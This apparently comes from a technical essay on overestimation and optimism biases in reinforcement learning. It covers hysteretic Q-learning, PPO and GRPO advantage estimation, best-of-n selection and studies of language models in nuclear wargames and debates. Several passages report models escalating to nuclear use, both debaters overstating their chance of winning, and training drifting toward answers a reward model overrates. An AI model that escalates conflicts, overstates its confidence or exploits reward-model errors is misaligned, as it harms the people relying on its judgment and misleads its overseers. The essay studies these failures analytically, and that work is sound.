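Some methods for training teams do the opposite and make agents optimistic about their partners. They address relative overgeneralization, in which an agent judges an action by its average result with a partner that is still exploring, rather than its result with one that has learned to cooperate. In one stag hunt, an agent gets 5 for hunting stag with its partner, −5 for hunting stag alone and 2 for hunting hare. Hunting stag averages 0 with a partner that chooses at random, so both agents learn to hunt hare, although they could get 5 each by hunting stag together.

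Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, uses a high learning rate when a result is better than estimated and a low one when it is worse. Suppose the rates are 0.1 and 0.01. With a partner that hunts stag half the time, the value of stag settles where upward and downward updates balance:

0.5 × 0.1 × (5 − Q) = 0.5 × 0.01 × (Q + 5)

This gives Q = 4.09, well above the value of hare. The agent acts as if its partner hunted stag 91 percent of the time, so the rule misrepresents the partner's behavior much as the imagined adversary does, but in the agent's favor.

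Lenient learning makes this optimism temporary. At first, the agent ignores most results that would lower an action's value, but it ignores fewer as it gains experience with that action. Ganguly and colleagues argue that lenient and hysteretic learning are both good at discovering cooperation but lose it when partners remain erratic, though they tested neither. Their argument fits lenient learners, which eventually become ordinary learners, better than hysteretic learners, whose tolerance for bad results doesn't decrease over time.

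That tolerance also applies to noise unrelated to the partner. Suppose an agent has only one action, whose rewards average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. With no future rewards and the same two learning rates, a hysteretic agent's estimate settles at about 0.9. If the action leads back to the same state and the discount factor is 0.9, bootstrapping raises the estimate to about 9. This is not maximization bias, since there is no choice of action. In a neural network, where changing one value also disturbs others, the rule would apply upward errors at the full learning rate and correct them at a tenth of that rate. Combined with the maximum in the Q-learning target, this could make overestimation considerably worse.

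In the game of chicken, optimism about the other agent leads to attacks. A hysteretic agent is indifferent between attacking and yielding when it acts as if its opponent attacked in one round in seven. With learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01, it does so when the opponent actually attacks in 62.5 percent of rounds. If both agents attack at this rate, they clash in 39 percent of rounds, compared with 2 percent for agents with accurate values, and each loses 0.36 per round on average.

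A hostile partner could also exploit the optimism. Suppose an agent receives rewards of 4, 2 or 0, as in the earlier stag hunt, but its partner benefits from leaving it to hunt alone, perhaps by stealing its supplies. An agent with equal learning rates switches to hare when the partner cooperates less than half the time. A hysteretic agent with rates of 0.1 and 0.01 keeps hunting stag as long as the partner cooperates more than 9 percent of the time. Just above that level, it averages about 0.36 per round, although it would get 2 from hunting hare. A lenient agent would eventually learn that hare is better and switch, unless the partner waited to defect until the agent was in a new situation where it was still lenient.

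## Language-model agents trained by policy gradients

A large language model also acts step by step. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. It often gets a single reward at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers usually train these models with policy gradient methods, which don't take a maximum over estimated action values, so their updates don't have maximization bias in the strict sense. The bias still occurs when someone scores several options with a noisy measure and keeps the best.

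### The policy gradient update

After each response, the training program changes the model's weights θ by

Δθ = α × (r − b) × Σ_t ∇ log π(o_t | s_t)

Here r is the reward, b is a baseline, and π(o_t | s_t) is the probability the model gave to token o_t after the text s_t. The gradient ∇ gives the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. Training makes the whole response more likely when the reward is above the baseline and less likely when it is below.

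Suppose an agent has a single weight, the log odds of attacking in the game of chicken, and attacks half the time. With a baseline of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, a single attack raises its attack rate to 52.5 percent if it earns 4 and lowers the rate to 41 percent if it earns −5.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) explain in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this update points, on average, in the direction that raises expected reward, as long as the baseline depends only on the state. The update uses the reward the agent actually received. A lucky attack moves the weights the wrong way, but unlucky attacks move them back, and no step selects the lucky ones. An action-value method can also avoid taking a maximum, as in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), which builds its targets from sampled rewards and the estimated value of the next state without searching for the best next token.

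PPO (proximal policy optimization) uses a critic as the baseline. The critic estimates V(s), the average reward the model will get from state s if it keeps behaving as it does now. Without discounting, the estimated advantage of a token is

Â_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …, where δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

With λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the actual reward minus V(s_t). A lower λ reduces noise but lets errors in the critic's later estimates affect the update. PPO also removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion at once, often 20 percent. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes the resulting objective as a pessimistic bound. This pessimism limits the size of each update but doesn't penalize unfamiliar actions.

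GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has no critic. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's advantage is

A_i = (r_i − group average) / group standard deviation

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the critic is typically as large as the model itself, so dropping it saves a lot of computation.

### One lucky success in a group of eight

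Suppose one of eight answers earns 1 and the others earn 0. The group average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) = 0.331. The success gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331 = +2.65, and each failure gets −0.125/0.331 = −0.38. (Programs that use the sample standard deviation get +2.47 and −0.35.)

If the model's true success rate is 2 percent, the exact normalized advantage of a success is 0.98/0.14 = 7, so the +2.65 given to a lucky success is not an overestimate. About 85 percent of groups would contain no success. Every advantage in those groups is zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

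Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, studied only the groups that produce an update. In these groups, correct answers to hard questions get too little credit, and wrong answers to easy questions get too small a penalty. For example, if the true success rate is 5 percent, the average in groups of eight with at least one success is about 15 percent, so the baseline is three times too high. Their correction improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. But the baseline is accurate on average over all groups, including those that produce no update. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average update for groups of eight would be wrong only in size, at 7/8 of its correct value.

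### How normalization can favor attacks

Dividing by the standard deviation causes more trouble when payoffs differ in size. Suppose an agent plays one round of chicken eight times, attacking once and yielding seven times, and its opponent makes the same move each time. If the opponent yields, the attack earns 4 and yielding earns 3, so the attack's normalized advantage is +2.65. If the opponent attacks, the attack earns −5 and yielding earns 1, so the attack's normalized advantage is −2.65, and a loss of 6 points counts only as much as a gain of 1.

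On average, the update then favors attacking whenever the opponent attacks less than half the time, although attacking has the higher expected payoff only when the opponent attacks in fewer than one round in seven. The advantages balance in the same way for any mix of attacks and yields. In a large population of such agents paired at random, the attack rate would settle near 50 percent. A quarter of rounds would end in a clash, and the average payoff would be 0.75 instead of 2.71.

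The problem remains if each round has its own opponent. Against opponents that attack 20 percent of the time, a lone attack in a group of eight gets an average advantage of about +0.84, although attacking is worth 0.4 less than yielding. Without the division, its average advantage is −0.35. These figures come from a calculation rather than an experiment, but they show how an agent could become too aggressive without overestimating any action value, and more data would not prevent this.

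Bereket and Leskovec found the same mechanism in forecasting. They trained models to predict the probability of yes-or-no outcomes and rewarded each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. With GRPO, a small artificial model moved to the most extreme forecasts available, 1 or 99 percent, depending on which outcome was more likely. If an opponent yields 80 percent of the time, such a model would forecast 99 percent, which makes attacking look worth 3.91 instead of 2.2.

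In a second test, a language model predicted the results of gene experiments. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.29 with GRPO and at most 0.04 with PPO or with GRPO without the division.

GRPO can also favor long answers, a bias that *OR Else* (2026) mentions in its survey of later corrections. The original objective divides each answer's update by the answer's length, so each token in a failed 1,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty given to each token in a failed 100-token answer.

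### Critic errors in long outputs

PPO's critic can be badly wrong when responses are long. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced one failure to the common practice of starting the critic from a reward model, a network that scores complete responses. A reward model gives low scores to unfinished text, so the critic underestimated the value of early states, and its estimate rose as the response grew. Every token therefore seemed to improve on the last. These apparent gains added up most for early tokens, which made their advantages too high. Training then favored early tokens over later ones, responses became shorter, and accuracy fell.

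With λ = 0.95, a token 100 steps before the final reward also receives only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 percent, of that reward. Yuan and colleagues trained the critic on a fixed model's responses beforehand and set λ to 1 for the critic and 0.95 for the policy. The score on problems from a mathematics competition for US high school students rose from 5.6 to 49.0. *VAPO* (2025) adopted both changes.

For an agent, the critic's ranking of actions matters more than its average error. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested PPO critics on simulated household and online shopping tasks. They returned to the same point in a task, tried several actions, played each one out several times and compared the average rewards with the critic's ranking. The ranking was little better than chance far from the end of a task, and its accuracy rose and fell during training. These measures don't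 show whether the critic's values were too high or too low.

Some pessimism may help when the critic is unreliable. In *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), crashes sometimes cut off an agent's attempt at a task. The agent learned faster and succeeded more often when the missing future reward was counted as zero than when the critic's estimate was used.

### Whether abandoned actions come back

A policy gradient agent's behavior can resemble the hot stove effect, even though the agent stores no estimate that could stay too low after bad luck. With two actions, the average change in the log odds of attacking is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the attack rate. The agent therefore learns about 25 times more slowly at an attack rate of 1 percent than at 50 percent. An action with a probability of 1 percent also appears in only about 8 percent of groups of eight. If a few unlucky clashes lower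 the attack rate, the agent can take a very long time to recover, even if attacking is the better choice.

Epsilon-greedy exploration does little to help language models. *QLASS* (2025) points out that random text rarely earns a reward, so a language model explores mostly by sampling from its current policy. PPO's clipping also slows the recovery of tokens that have become unlikely. For example, with a clipping limit of 20 percent, the incentive to raise a token's probability from 1 percent ends at 1.2 percent until the next round of sampling.

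Developers have two partial remedies. Many add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which pulls abandoned actions back toward their original probability. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, uses unequal clipping limits to counter entropy collapse, in which a model's answers become nearly identical. Neither remedy distinguishes a good action with an unlucky start from a bad one. To test for a hot stove effect, researchers could train many copies of one model in the same game. They could then check whether copies whose first attacks failed still attack less at the end, even where attacking would bring more reward.

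### Picking the best of many answers

In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. That score is a maximum over noisy estimates, so it tends to overestimate the quality of the chosen answer.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured the effect with a small language model and up to 512 answers per question. They also tested a penalty for unfamiliar answers. They trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and used its error on a new answer as the penalty. The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that were correct on school mathematics problems and on varied reasoning tasks.

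| Score used to choose | Mathematics, best n | Mathematics, n = 512 | Reasoning, best n | Reasoning, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

Ordinary noise explains why the selected answer's score is too high, but not why accuracy falls. Suppose true quality and scoring error are independent and both have a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of eight answers then has an average score of 2.0, and the highest-scoring of 512 has an average score of 4.3. Half of each average is real quality, so quality rises along with the overestimate. For quality to fall, the errors must be larger or more favorable for unusual answers, which appear more often as the number of answers grows. Yu and colleagues give this explanation, and the success of their penalty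 supports it.

The penalty is a form of value pessimism, so it also lowers the scores of good answers that happen to be unusual.

Training against a reward model has a similar effect over many updates. The sampled scores accurately reflect the reward model's output, but they increasingly overstate the quality of the answers as the language model drifts toward answers that the reward model scores too highly. The penalty for leaving the reference model limits this drift. Yuan and colleagues avoided a learned reward by checking answers with fixed rules. Yu and colleagues measured over-optimization by selection, so their figures don't show how large the error becomes in training.

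### Searches, checkpoints and Q-values

Some agents choose each step by searching. QLASS, for example, trains a network to estimate Q-values for an agent's possible next steps and uses them to guide the search. The estimated value of the chosen step will tend to be too high. With five equally good steps and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the step with the highest estimate is overestimated by 0.12 on average. If a value model ranks distant steps as poorly as the critics that Liu and colleagues tested, chance mostly determines which step gets the highest estimate.

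Developers also save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and often keep the one with the best test score. That score overestimates later performance. If 20 checkpoints all answer 50 percent of questions correctly and each takes its own test of 500 questions, the best score averages about 54 percent. Checkpoints of one model usually take the same test and make similar mistakes, so the overestimate should be smaller in practice.

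A fresh test corrects this kind of error, but not a fault in the scoring itself. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* constructs a case in which even unlimited data from a randomized experiment doesn't help, because the prediction model is accurate on average and fails only near the option it recommends. That case involves choices between treatments, but a reward model that misjudges one checkpoint's style would cause the same problem. None of the language-model studies described here reports the gap for checkpoints.

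The methods closest to Q-learning train Q-values from a fixed record of past behavior. *VLM Q-Learning* (2025) notes that ordinary Q-learning works poorly here because the agent can't test its overestimates.

In *Digi-Q*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to operate a phone, using the average value of its likely actions in the next state as part of the target instead of the maximum. They used the maximum afterwards, when the agent proposed several actions for each screen and was trained to imitate the one with the highest Q-value. The agent did 21.2 percent better than the best earlier method, in relative terms. This is evidence that the Q-values were useful, but it doesn't show that they were accurate.

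*Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes another method, which fits the Q-values directly to the rewards that followed in the data, so its target also contains no maximum. But the agent then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(β × Q), so noise in the Q-values still affects its choices. With β = 4, two equally good actions whose estimates differ by 0.5 get probabilities of 88 and 12 percent.

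### Language models in simulated crises

Several studies have put language models in charge of countries in simulated crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) describes an early wargame among invented nations in which GPT-4-Base sometimes launched a full nuclear attack. One reason it gave was "I just want to have peace in the world." A base model is trained only to predict text, without rewards, so errors in learned action values can't explain this choice.

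Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play 21 nuclear crises against each other or themselves, over a total of 329 turns. On every turn, each side forecast the other's move, then both chose their own moves simultaneously. The options ranged from surrender (−95) to all-out nuclear war (1,000), but the models were given only descriptions of them, not the numbers.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Opponent's move minus forecast |
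|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 100% | 33% | −6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 25% | 38% | −55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0% | 75% | +43 |

No model made a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but two of those came from random accidents that the simulation added to GPT-5.2's already extreme choices.

The models forecast their opponent's move, not their own payoff, and these forecasts fit the overestimation hypothesis poorly. GPT-5.2 expected too little aggression from its rivals, which in a game of chicken would make attacking look better than it is. Yet it was the most restrained model in games without a deadline. Escalation also often succeeded by the simulation's own standard. Claude escalated steadily and won every game without a deadline, while GPT-5.2 began to win when deadlines made it escalate. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline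 may not be the only cause of this change.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a scenario in which a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the opponent couldn't retaliate, so a model that chose to launch wasn't overestimating the value of doing so. With the payoffs fixed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs when an English prompt told it to reason in English, and in 37 percent when an otherwise identical prompt told it to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

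*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, and to use them in less than 2 percent. The combined rate of threats and use averaged 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States. All five runs of the same prompt gave the same answer only 43 percent of the time. The scenarios have no payoffs and no correct answers, so the results can't show that a model overvalued escalation.

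None of these crisis studies appears to have compared a model's predicted payoff from escalating with the actual payoff. Without that comparison, escalation isn't evidence of overestimation. The models may be imitating strategic writing in their training text, or following an instruction to win in their prompts. The effects of language, country and deadline make both explanations plausible.

### Debaters that both expect to win

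The closest measurement of mutual optimism comes from debates. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate in pairs and privately state their chance of winning after each round. These estimates should average 50 percent, since only one side can win, but the average rose from 73 percent at the start to 83 percent at the end. In 62 percent of debates between different models, both sides finished by putting their chance of winning above 75 percent.

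Models that debated copies of themselves estimated their chance of winning at 64 percent at the start and 75 percent at the end. When the researchers told them that their chance was exactly 50 percent, their estimates still rose from 50 percent to 57.

Errors of this size could matter in a conflict. Suppose two sides can split a prize of 10 equally, getting 5 each, or fight for all of it and lose 3 each in the fight. If each side accurately estimates its chance of winning at 50 percent, fighting is worth 2. If each estimates 83 percent, fighting seems worth 5.3, so both would reject the split. The debating models, however, had no option to settle and no penalty for losing. Human college debaters in an earlier study gave themselves a 65 percent chance on average, so the models may have picked up some of their confidence from human writing.

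### Measuring expected and actual payoffs

The test proposed earlier for Gathering, the apple-collecting game, would also suit a simulated crisis with explicit payoffs. Researchers would ask the model to estimate its payoff from escalating and from its best peaceful option, instead of reading action values from a network, and then play out each choice 100 times. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 4, each average would have a standard error of about 0.4. Researchers could then tell the model the measured averages and see whether it escalates less. This last step matters because the model's stated estimates may have little influence on its choices.

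The double estimator applies directly to agents that use best-of-n selection. One reward model would choose the response and a separately trained one would score it, which would expose errors the two don't share. Researchers could also vary n. With n = 1 there is no selection, so a rise in escalation as n grows would suggest that the reward model is the cause.

GRPO stores no action values, so the double estimator has nothing to correct. It is more useful to compare agents that learn the game of chicken with and without the division by the standard deviation. If the opponent makes the same move throughout each group and agents meet at random in a large population, the calculation above predicts an attack rate near 50 percent with the division and near 14 percent without it.
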